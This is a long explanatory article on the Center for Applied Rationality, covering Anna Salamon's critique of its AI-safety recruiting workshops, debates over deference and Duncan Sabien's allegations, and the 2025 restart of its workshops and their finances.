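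The staff also claimed more authority than Salamon now thinks they had. They presented themselves as having knowledge they could teach, which helped to justify the fee. She felt obliged to maintain that CFAR was run in the best or most rational way, so when someone publicly suggested an improvement, she thought she had to adopt it, refute it, or keep such people from knowing enough to criticise the next plan. She feared that many of her staff would become discouraged if even a small, vocal minority said they were doing it wrong.

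Salamon tried to make the AIRCS workshops impressive. MIRI kept its research private, so guests could not judge it directly, and she wanted them to see how well the staff could think. She writes in *Comment reply* that this led her to avoid asking ignorant questions about neural networks. She shared opinions on alignment that she could defend, often based on her guess at what Yudkowsky thought, and tended to withhold her own views when they might look foolish. She also chose classes partly to make the staff seem competent.

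She calls this minor and fairly normal, and most employers do something like it. But in December 2016 she had promised to avoid any method that would work less well if people knew how it worked. This one fails that test, because guests would have been less impressed by the ideas the staff showed them if they had known that the staff were hiding weaker ones. The workshop was meant to encourage honest thinking about AI, but the instructor and Arthur, the applicant, were both trying to look good, and Arthur kept his largest objection to himself.

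### Why the techniques did not compound

CFAR had hoped that its techniques would help people solve hard problems, and that those people's experience would then improve the techniques. This required knowing which techniques helped. According to *Comment reply*, the staff kept or dropped a class mostly based on how convincing they found it, how much guests liked it, and whether guests changed in ways the staff approved of. They paid much less attention to whether it helped anyone make lasting progress on a problem in the outside world.

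Salamon thinks this is because such checks are slow and often disappointing. An instructor who spends six months finding out whether a class helps engineers will have less to show than a colleague who invents three exciting classes in that time, and the colleague will get the attention. Before CFAR existed, Yudkowsky had proposed as a remedy that teachers of rationality also do serious work in another field and earn at least as much respect for it as for their teaching. CFAR mostly did without such outside work.

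Salamon had expected that working toward their own goals would firmly test guests' beliefs. But guests often wanted to do well in a career, a relationship or public speaking, where people can feel they are succeeding because they have persuaded others, or themselves. In carpentry, by contrast, a badly made joint fails whatever the carpenter believes. Salamon came to believe that relatively few of the goals people brought to a workshop tested their beliefs that firmly.

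Progress in AI safety could not serve as the test either, because it took years to learn whether a technique had helped with alignment research. It took only days to see whether a technique had made a guest more interested in an AI career or more inclined to defer to MIRI. Salamon says she chose and promoted techniques partly on this quicker evidence, while sincerely telling herself that she was helping people think.

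Salamon's main example is "internal double crux", in which a person argues both sides of an inner disagreement. She based it partly on how mathematicians read a textbook. A reader may accept that a proof is sound but still not see why the theorem has to be true, so they argue with themselves until they do. Salamon led many people through a 90-minute version about whether AI risk was real, hoping to combine their gut expectations with their explicit reasoning. She featured the technique prominently at AIRCS and the MIRI summer fellows programme, largely because it often seemed to persuade people to take AI risk seriously.

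Salamon now suspects that people often used it to talk themselves out of well-founded doubts. A man she calls Bob had burnt out badly while working on AI safety. After a session with her, he happily reported that he was no longer very worried about burnout and went back to work on AI safety. A year or so later he burnt out badly again. Salamon says she has several similar stories about other people and subjects.

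The lawyer who objected to CFAR's new focus in December 2016 had warned that staff might come to favour methods that supported their view of AI. Salamon had designed the technique to help people find the truth, so her case suggests that good intentions do little to prevent this bias.

Such mistakes are also hard to undo, because a person has to judge the change with the same mind she has changed. Salamon mentions adults who decided as children never to be angry, so that they wouldn't resemble an angry parent. Their anger might have helped them recognize that the decision was a bad one, but they had cut themselves off from it.

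A participant in the discussion remembered the classes differently. In this account, the instructors told people to be open to either outcome and to let the wordless side express itself, which taught the participant to listen to such feelings. The participant asked whether Bob's case was typical. Salamon gives no count of successes and failures, so the technique may have helped most people and misled some.

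Research did occasionally provide the test Salamon wanted. She says a class called "Focusing for research", on noticing when a question is slightly wrong, was included partly because it helped with actual problems. When the programmer Edward Kmett tried it, he had a small breakthrough on something he had been stuck on.

### Other explanations

Commenters on *Comment reply* offered other reasons for CFAR's limited progress. A former staff member who writes as Unreal thought Salamon had paid too little attention to how hard the task was. Perhaps very few people had the potential to respond effectively to AI risk, in which case no curriculum would have produced many who could, or perhaps the training needs ten years to show results. Unreal also thought that modern culture discourages original thinking from childhood, and that CFAR had lacked the courage to resist it. Salamon agreed that this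 last point seemed important but wanted clearer concepts to describe it.

Another commenter, who knew the European workshops, thought CFAR had got quite far and that its surroundings deserved some of the blame. The San Francisco Bay Area is an excellent place to raise money and spread ideas, so people there might benefit from lessons in rationality, but it might be a poor place to develop them. The commenter also pointed out that correcting one error can make a person worse off if a second error was cancelling it out. Suppose a project will take 100 hours and bring a benefit worth 150 hours of work. Someone who underestimates the work at 50 hours, and values the distant benefit at only 75, will rightly start it. If a class teaches her to estimate the work correctly but doesn't change how she values the future, she will compare 75 with 100 and give up.

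These explanations are more compatible than they seem. Teachers in a place that rewards persuasion find it harder to notice which techniques work, and a teacher who cannot notice this will also miss the errors that cancel out. The success of Tetlock's forecasting course, where people soon learned whether they had been right, gives Salamon's view some support. Unreal's suggestion that the training takes ten years is the hardest to assess, because almost any result before then would be consistent with it.

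One reader asked whether CFAR's staff had ever imagined CFAR failing in advance, as they taught guests to do in Murphyjitsu. They had imagined particular workshops failing and CFAR running out of money. Salamon could not remember doing much of this for their long-term goals, and wrote, "I wish we had."

### Newcomers who defer

Salamon also thinks CFAR made a basic error about what rationality is, by mostly treating it as a skill that individuals have or lack and neglecting the ability to resist pressure from a group. Some of her colleagues had argued that rationality involves this ability, but she hadn't known what to do about their view.

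Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a mathematician who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, has examined that pressure most closely in *Dangers of deference*, which he wrote in September 2022 and posted the following January. By deference he means adopting someone's beliefs, orders or aims without the reasons behind them. He argues that someone who defers cannot tell when new evidence should change a belief, because she does not know what the belief rests on. She also has little reason to look for evidence, since she will defer anyway, so the group never hears what she might have noticed. Her work also becomes discouraging, because she cannot fully see for herself why it is worth doing.

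The group also becomes too confident. Suppose a researcher finds evidence that doubles the odds of advanced AI within ten years, and nine colleagues adopt her opinion without adding any evidence. A newcomer who began at even odds and treats all ten opinions as independent evidence will double the odds ten times, end up at odds of 1,024 to 1, and feel 99.9 per cent sure. The evidence supports odds of only two to one, or about 67 per cent.

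*Dangers of deference* also warns that when a person puts on an act for outsiders, those who defer to her may copy it. This applies directly to AIRCS, where a guest who modelled his opinions on what Salamon said would have picked up the views she felt able to defend in public, without the doubts she kept to herself.

Benson-Tilsen connected this to CFAR in October 2025, in the discussion of the announcement that CFAR would resume workshops. He said that the earlier programmes had often been very helpful, including to him, but had also quite often damaged people's thinking "for group-related reasons". He thought CFAR, and perhaps Salamon in particular, had not done nearly enough to treat newcomers as "authors of the group narrative". An author in this sense could argue that the group was working on the wrong problem and expect it to consider changing course, whereas Alec could only ask which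 of the existing careers counted.

Salamon makes a similar argument with chess. A player who makes the moves she believes in learns from each defeat what was wrong with her thinking, but she learns less if she follows a friend's recommendations, because the reasoning that failed wasn't hers. Salamon fears that guests who get used to trying odd things with their minds, on an instructor's word that it will somehow help with AI risk, may later do the same for a cult leader. She adds, "I speak from experience", but gives no details.

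In *The problem of graceful deference* (2025), Benson-Tilsen accepts that everyone has to defer sometimes, because a person can become an expert on only a few of the questions she cares about. His *Tools for deferring gracefully*, from the same month, adds that deference can make a question look settled when it is not. One reader of the earlier essay suggested relying on trusted people to say what is worth investigating, and then judging the matter oneself. Alec could have let MIRI convince him that alignment deserved a month of study, and then reached his own conclusions.

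### How well the criticism stands up

Other CFAR instructors confirm parts of Salamon's account. Jack Carroll, who taught at the old workshops and at the one in November 2025, recalled feeling like the embodiment of CFAR at the earlier ones, feeling pressure to hold a certain pose, and hiding from guests outside class as much as possible. Carroll also described having felt "at war" with participants, but withdrew the remark as an exaggeration, and attributed some of the later improvement to having less social anxiety. Leah, who taught at CFAR for a year in its early days, remembered that some colleagues were clearly there to reduce existential risk, but this was not her own reason and had much less influence on how she saw the curriculum and the guests.

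Duncan Sabien went further than Salamon in 2025, alleging that when some staff could make use of participants, they had not even tried to look after them properly. He thought more than 95 per cent of participants had not been affected, and said he could not be more specific. Another commenter replied that nobody can answer an accusation without details. Salamon denied Sabien's allegation and said her regrets were about how CFAR influenced the thinking of groups.

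The main evidence for Salamon's claims about her own hidden motives is her word. She wrote *Comment reply* without consulting most of her former colleagues, and says she often did not realise at the time what was guiding her. Someone who has just changed her mind about a large part of her life may blame her old mistakes for more of her actions than they explain. Her account of what she did at AIRCS is more reliable, because it describes specific choices that reflect badly on her.

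Salamon still counts double crux, goal factoring and the inner simulator among CFAR's real achievements, along with workshops where people often became more reflective for several days and, to a lesser extent, for months. She also rejects the idea that rationalists should have stayed closer to mainstream opinion, because she thinks universities and middle-class culture restrict people's thinking too. She believes the old workshops were "probably good for people on net", particularly for those who came briefly and kept other influences in their lives. But she suspects some guests suffered subtle damage to their skills, outlook or taste that neither they nor CFAR could easily detect.

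CFAR's surveys cannot show whether she is right, because they relied on participants' reports about themselves. Bob, for example, would probably have looked like a success if CFAR had surveyed him in the months after his session.

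## The 2025 restart without AI recruiting

CFAR stopped its regular workshops early in 2020 and held only four more before November 2025. The pandemic explains why the gap began better than it explains why the gap lasted so long. In the comments on CFAR's September 2025 announcement, Salamon wrote that the restart had taken her five years because the ways groups distort their members' thinking are hard to fix piecemeal. She had first tested her ideas in a couple of smaller workshops.

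### Prague, 2022

The four workshops, which CFAR described as experimental, took place in autumn 2022 in a village about 90 minutes from Prague. Staff dropped the bugs list and asked guests what they wanted and how to move towards it. CFAR charged nothing, partly because it wanted guests to feel like collaborators rather than customers. It wrote that the odds of workshops in California in spring 2023 were "higher than ever" but made no promises, and no workshops took place there that spring.

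Gregory Lewis, a doctor, objected strongly to the announcement on the EA Forum. He argued that CFAR's handling of Brent Dill should disqualify it from running intensive residential retreats, however frankly it had confessed. He wrote that a doctor who candidly describes a series of grossly incompetent mistakes may still lose the right to practise, as may a teacher who lets an assistant try to take a pupil away from a school trip. He saw little evidence that CFAR's safeguards had improved. Another commenter replied that medicine is a poor comparison because doctors' mistakes often kill people, and that many leading effective altruists had benefited from the workshops. Lewis answered that most jobs have a few tasks in which almost no failure is tolerable, and that protecting people in one's care is usually one of them.

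Salamon replied that CFAR had stopped running programmes for minors. That addressed the most serious part of the Dill case, although Open Philanthropy still funded the SPARC camp through CFAR that year. She also said adults should not expect CFAR to vet people especially carefully. An organiser wrote that the team knew about the earlier mistakes and could do better. A reader asked which safeguards were now in place, such as a code of conduct or a named person to handle complaints, but nobody in the thread answered.

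### The pilots

The restart began almost by accident in June 2025, when Davis Kingsley, a CFAR instructor, noticed that Arbor Summer Camp, an event with many unrelated tracks, was looking for sessions. He offered to teach some rationality classes. Other instructors joined him, and the classes grew into a small workshop (Kingsley, 2025, *June 2025 Experimental Mini-Workshop*), which made the staff want to do more.

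In September CFAR announced two full workshops, in California from 5 to 9 November and near Austin, Texas, from 21 to 25 January 2026. Salamon called them pilots because she wanted to be free to stop if the problems proved too hard. In June 2026 *Upcoming CFAR Workshop*, by Kingsley and pregreene, announced a third, in the San Francisco Bay Area from 30 September to 4 October. CFAR was then behind the pace of about four workshops it had expected to run in 2026.

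The length and the number of guests are the same as before. Much of the rest has changed:

| | 2012–2020 | Since 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Rationality, increasingly for the sake of AI safety, with recruiting for MIRI | Rationality, with no aim of recruiting for AI safety |
| Staff hours | Mostly full-time, often 60 hours a week or more | All very part-time, paid by the hour |
| Price | $3,900 | $2,000 to $5,000, depending on income |
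| Classes | CFAR's established techniques | About two-thirds classic, one-third new |
| Claimed authority | Instructors have knowledge to pass on | Instructors are fellow enthusiasts who have tested the classes |
| Income | Mostly AI-risk donors, plus fees, many from effective altruists | Fees, venue rental, and donors who like the project itself |

The lowest price is for people under 25 or earning less than $75,000 a year, and the highest is for those earning more than $170,000. Adjusted for inflation, even the highest price is below what CFAR charged in 2012. Participants can still ask for a refund if, two weeks after returning home, they think the workshop was not worth it.

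Salamon made the staff part-time mainly for their own sake. She compares the old team to a touring band, because they were often exhausted but had to keep having intense personal conversations in one place after another. Instructors also used CFAR's techniques on colleagues to get more work out of them, which she now thinks was unwholesome. People with other jobs and other sources of meaning can more easily admit that CFAR should change or close. Part-time teaching is also closer to Yudkowsky's old proposal that teachers of rationality do serious work elsewhere. Salamon writes that he recommended it before she believed in it.

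### What the new classes are for

The bugs list has returned, along with trigger-action plans, the inner simulator and most of the better-known classes. The new third of the curriculum is grouped under the heading "honoring who-ness", which means treating a person, oneself included, as much larger than anybody's plan or theory of them. The idea draws partly on the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that no central planner can gather all the knowledge spread among the people in an economy. CFAR applies this to the mind, arguing that the conscious part does not have all the knowledge held in the rest. Other classes cover pride in craftsmanship, sources of energy for hard or socially risky work, and keeping a log of times when one's own reactions are surprising.

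CFAR judges the techniques in these classes by a different test, which Salamon explained in the comments on its December 2025 fundraising post. She was replying to a man who had attended a joint MIRI and CFAR workshop in 2018 and now believed that emotional blocks were the main reason people decide badly. He listed half a dozen other retreats that try to remove these blocks and asked what CFAR offered that they did not. Salamon said CFAR was betting on combining attention to feelings with careful reasoning about which habits of thought lead to true beliefs, and that the other retreats were much weaker at the reasoning.

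Rationalists traditionally judged a technique by whether it made beliefs more accurate and whether it helped people reach their stated goals. Salamon keeps the first test but has replaced the second with signs such as a flash of pride, a source of energy, or a sense of being one whole person. She made the change because she thinks conscious goals can override the rest of the mind, as they did for people who burned out over AI. She no longer likes internal double crux, the technique Bob used before he went back to work and burned out again.

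Pride and energy, the new signs, share a weakness with the enthusiasm that used to keep a class in the programme. They appear within days, and a guest can be wrong about what caused them. In September 2025, Salamon listed the lack of firmer checks among her unsolved problems. She admired how people at the Burning Man festival experiment with their identities while also repairing electronic sculptures, which either work or don't, and wrote that CFAR's workshops had too little of this. One reader offered to run data puzzles with known answers. Salamon liked the idea but worried that laptops would distract people from the retreat.

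CFAR also tells guests to rely on their own judgement. Its instructors have spent time testing the classes but try not to suggest that guests should therefore believe them. On its home page, CFAR invites people to bring their own schools of thought and their "beefs with 'the rationalists'", and labels its old testimonials as coming from before 2020. A reader wondered whether this meant nobody was in charge. Salamon replied that she was executive director and "the buck stops with me", though instructors could test classes that she would not have chosen. Another reader said that teaching particular techniques means giving direction, and that guests may be confused if the setting suggests that everything is open. He wanted CFAR to say which parts were directed and which were open.

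### AI and Salamon's motives

In the December post, Salamon wrote that CFAR was not working backwards from a better outcome for AI, from a wish to "help recruit people to AI safety work", or from persuading people to support better AI policy. This reversed her December 2016 statement that CFAR would plan by working backwards from AI safety. It also went further than her 2016 promises, which concerned how staff would treat guests but still let the choice of guests depend on AI.

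Her own motives are less clear. She wrote that they "do and don't relate to AI safety", called the matter complicated, and promised to post about them separately in about a day. One possible motive appears in the fundraising post, where she hopes that people who learn to check the results of their own actions will be less inclined to help AI companies, though she adds that this is only a hope. She also says that she no longer approaches guests in "emergency mode" about AI. A director can care about AI and still run workshops that do not serve that concern, but guests cannot directly check whether she does. They can look at whom CFAR invites back, but it has not yet invited people back often enough to show a pattern.

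Recruiting had also become less useful to MIRI. By 2025 MIRI had given up the research for which AIRCS found programmers and was prioritizing policy and public communication. That shift does not explain Salamon's decision, because she had changed her mind years earlier, but it meant that CFAR had less to lose by not recruiting than it would have had in 2018.

One former guest doubted that CFAR's declared purpose makes much difference. The guest wrote that about ten years earlier, CFAR had given them the push to start studying how to contribute to AI capabilities, which means making systems more powerful rather than safer. The guest now regretted this and suspected that most ways of making people more effective end up helping the least cautious AI researchers. This is one person's account, but CFAR cannot prevent such outcomes by changing its aims, because if the training works, guests will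 use it for whatever they already want to do.

### Duncan Sabien's objection

The most serious criticism of the restart came from Duncan Sabien, CFAR's former curriculum director. In a comment on the September announcement, he wrote that he would strongly discourage his friends and family from going. He had not been involved with CFAR since 2019 and could not confidently predict what the new workshops would be like. But he distrusted the motives, methods and competence of some of the team, and did not believe they would reliably meet their duty of care. In June 2022 he had emailed at least one of them to say that they should not take part in anything like this, because they had repeatedly caused harm and he expected them to do so again. He received no reply.

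When someone asked what made guests vulnerable, Sabien answered that they spend days in an isolated place, away from their normal routines, reconsidering their goals and values among instructors of clearly higher status. He had once assumed that everyone at CFAR felt bound to protect guests, much as doctors and therapists are bound by professional rules, but he said he had "directly observed" that this was untrue. According to him, certain staff had various agendas, often undisclosed, that could put a guest's interests second, third or lower. He concluded that the old workshops had not been careful enough and, in a crucial way, had not even been trying.

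Sabien thought more than 95 per cent of participants had no such problem. He alleged that the others were people a staff member thought they could use in some interesting way and might try to manoeuvre without telling them. If his figure held for all the roughly 1,900 attendances CFAR has counted, at most about 95 would be affected. He had not counted cases, so the percentage is only a rough guide to how common he thinks the problem was.

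He also said why assurances would not satisfy him. He believed that some people had failed at this repeatedly, each time in a new way after fixing the previous problem, and he said he had been hurt by trusting Salamon's earlier statements that she had understood the problems. He saw no reason to expect improvement now that he, Julia Galef, Dan Keys and another colleague were gone. He said the agendas did not concern only AI, so ending the recruiting would not meet his objection either.

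Sabien did not describe any incident. At first he said he did not want to damage the community needlessly. Another commenter urged him to be specific so that readers could judge the conduct for themselves and CFAR could answer, and warned that a vague accusation would hang over CFAR for years because nobody could resolve it. Sabien replied that he was being as specific as he could under constraints, many of which he wished did not exist, but he did not say what they were.

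### Salamon's reply

Salamon denied the allegation. She said she had felt a duty of care towards participants and still did, and that when she had an agenda, such as recruiting for AI safety, she had generally told the participant concerned. She was answering an earlier version of Sabien's comment, which she remembered as saying specifically that she had not disclosed conflicts of interest. Sabien listed his later edits and said the central claim had not changed. Salamon then broadened her denial, saying she did not agree that there had ever been problems of the kind he described and thought that she and other staff had followed the basic ethical rules throughout.

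She distinguished CFAR's obligations to individual participants from its effects on how groups think. She believes CFAR met the obligations, which include honesty, kindness, confidentiality and attention to a guest's wellbeing. Her regrets are about the effects on groups, as when career advice becomes a test of membership and people stop voicing their doubts. Someone who is considerate to every guest can still contribute to this.

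The distinction is reasonable, but her own examples do not always fit it clearly. Bob had well-founded doubts about returning to AI safety work and lost them in a session with her. She was not deceiving him, because she sincerely thought she was helping. But by her later account, she had favoured the technique partly because it often persuaded people to take AI risk seriously. An instructor can put a guest's interests second without noticing, and would then honestly deny it.

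This does not show that Sabien is right. He alleges something worse than an unnoticed bias, and several former colleagues remember the workshops differently. Eli Tyre, who knew AIRCS well, said Salamon's account broadly matched his own experience. Sabien pointed out that if a process harms only a few people, most of those who were there will truthfully say they were treated well. He also cited the votes on his first comment, which had a score of −2 from 18 voters, and thought nearly half of them had agreed with him. Such a split would be unsurprising if he were right, but also if readers were divided over whether to trust him. During his three years on the staff he could see things guests could not, so his warning deserves some weight, but without details nobody else can tell how much.

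Salamon brought up the dispute from the comments in the December fundraising post. She told potential donors that Sabien had spoken strongly against CFAR, and that several old friends and colleagues had more quietly doubted the plan. Most of the people she heard from were enthusiastic. She wanted to show that CFAR could now acknowledge opposition to something and still continue with it.

### Whom CFAR admits

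The same post said CFAR was considering bringing back its co-founder Valentine Smith as workshop staff, which bears on both Lewis's and Sabien's concerns. Salamon quoted CFAR's earlier statement that Smith would have no staff or volunteer role in future. That statement, from CFAR's 2019 account of the Dill case, referred to an unnamed employee who had asked on Dill's behalf whether he could invite a student to Burning Man. CFAR attributed this mostly to Dill's influence.

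Salamon wrote that she had worked closely with Smith for two years at LARC/Bramble, a smaller CFAR spin-off, and had found it "comfortable, wholesome, and generative". She also wanted someone who had seen CFAR's early failures. She announced the idea in a fundraiser so that people who objected could withhold their money. She was open about it, and CFAR no longer runs camps for minors. But the 2019 statement was meant to reassure people about safety, and it does that less well if CFAR can reconsider it.

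She was more cautious about Michael Vassar, whose part in several breakdowns remains in dispute. She credited him with teaching her a lot about rationality and influencing her change of mind in 2020. She would not want him at an introductory workshop, though she might invite him to an alumni reunion. She listed making safety and vetting the highest priority among the principles that readers might wrongly assume CFAR holds. She wrote that CFAR cares about safety, "but not to the exclusion of all else".

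### What guests said

CFAR reported that the November workshop "went quite well". Salamon based this mainly on the exit surveys and the mood of the staff, who enjoyed reading the surveys instead of feeling battered by them. More guests than usual remarked on how friendly rationalists are in person.

The best-liked activity was Questing, which took three and a half hours on the last day. One guest, the "hero", works on anything they like for about ten minutes while another, the "sidekick", helps as directed, and then they swap. Similar exercises had left many earlier guests feeling hurried or attacked. Salamon took the better reception as a sign that staff were no longer trying to do something to their guests. This is encouraging about the problem that worried her most, but it comes from one workshop, run by people who very much hoped for this result. She gives no scores, and the guests gave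 their feedback as they were leaving, before they could know which effects would last.

*My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop* is a first-hand account by a guest who flew in from Australia for the workshop near Austin, which took place in January 2026 despite the title. Classes had six to ten students, and the ones the author enjoyed most began with about 20 minutes of examples, then about 40 minutes of practice in pairs. The author learned more from looking for cruxes with a partner than from reading about it. In another class, the author realised that they had been judging other people's happiness by imagining their own mind in the same situation. Some people cried in the evening groups of three. The classes varied in quality, and some of the more theoretical or ideological ones went over the author's head.

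*My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop* reports that the clearest benefit came during Questing, when talking with instructors saved the author at least 20 hours on a research problem. The author called this professional advice and thought it was probably available elsewhere, but doubted that they would have asked for it in a less open setting. Given the day of flights, they thought the trip may not have been worth the time overall. They also guessed that a local group working through the same material might get a fifth of the value. If so, most of what CFAR offers comes from the people and the setting, as Salamon has long believed, and a handbook cannot replace it.

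The author had decided to go partly because of CFAR's 2015 study, and compared the gain in work satisfaction it reported favourably to the effect of antidepressants. A commenter pointed out that antidepressant trials measure improvement over a placebo, whereas CFAR's study had no control group. The author agreed and suggested comparing CFAR's guests with people who attend other rationalist gatherings, which would help separate the effect of the classes from that of good company. CFAR has not yet made this comparison.

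### Paying for the new model

The November workshop lost about $28,400. CFAR says that 25 guests paying full price would make a workshop profitable, so the loss came from discounts, empty places or both. If 25 guests came, CFAR needed about $1,100 more from each to break even. CFAR expected to lose about $130,600 on four workshops in 2026, partly because it had to rent a venue in Austin.

CFAR also budgeted $72,000 for administration, about $25,000 for developing classes, and a net $20,000 to $50,000 for its house in Bodega Bay, which it rents to other groups. Together these come to a shortfall of roughly $250,000 to $280,000 for the year. CFAR had $129,000 in December 2025. It set a basic fundraising target of $125,000, which would just about have covered the rest, and a higher target of $200,000.

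CFAR later wrote on the crowdfunding site Manifund that "we fell short on our fundraising goal", without giving the amount raised. It said the donations had paid staff working on the new workshops. The same page lists two large gifts from 2025: $150,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $166,000 from a private donor. Together they exceed the shortfall expected for 2026. The fund also supported CFAR when it was recruiting for AI safety, and Salamon expected more money from the fund. CFAR no longer asks for donations on the grounds that they will help with AI, but it still depends partly on a donor concerned about existential risk.

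Salamon had warned that nobody had yet shown the new model could pay for itself. She guessed that CFAR would survive, but if the model can't pay for itself, she plans "to fold" instead of returning to the old one. She also plans to close CFAR if she cannot find a way to run it that leaves staff, guests and donors no worse off. She says she may revise her views and that her principles are not permanent promises. She intends to review them every three months and announce any change.

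Salamon wrote that CFAR would probably carry on even if nobody donated to the fundraiser. It could sell the Bodega Bay house, which she thought would cover a few years of its current expenses. She added that CFAR would "of course" quit if the guests also wanted their time back and nobody interesting cared to discuss the work.
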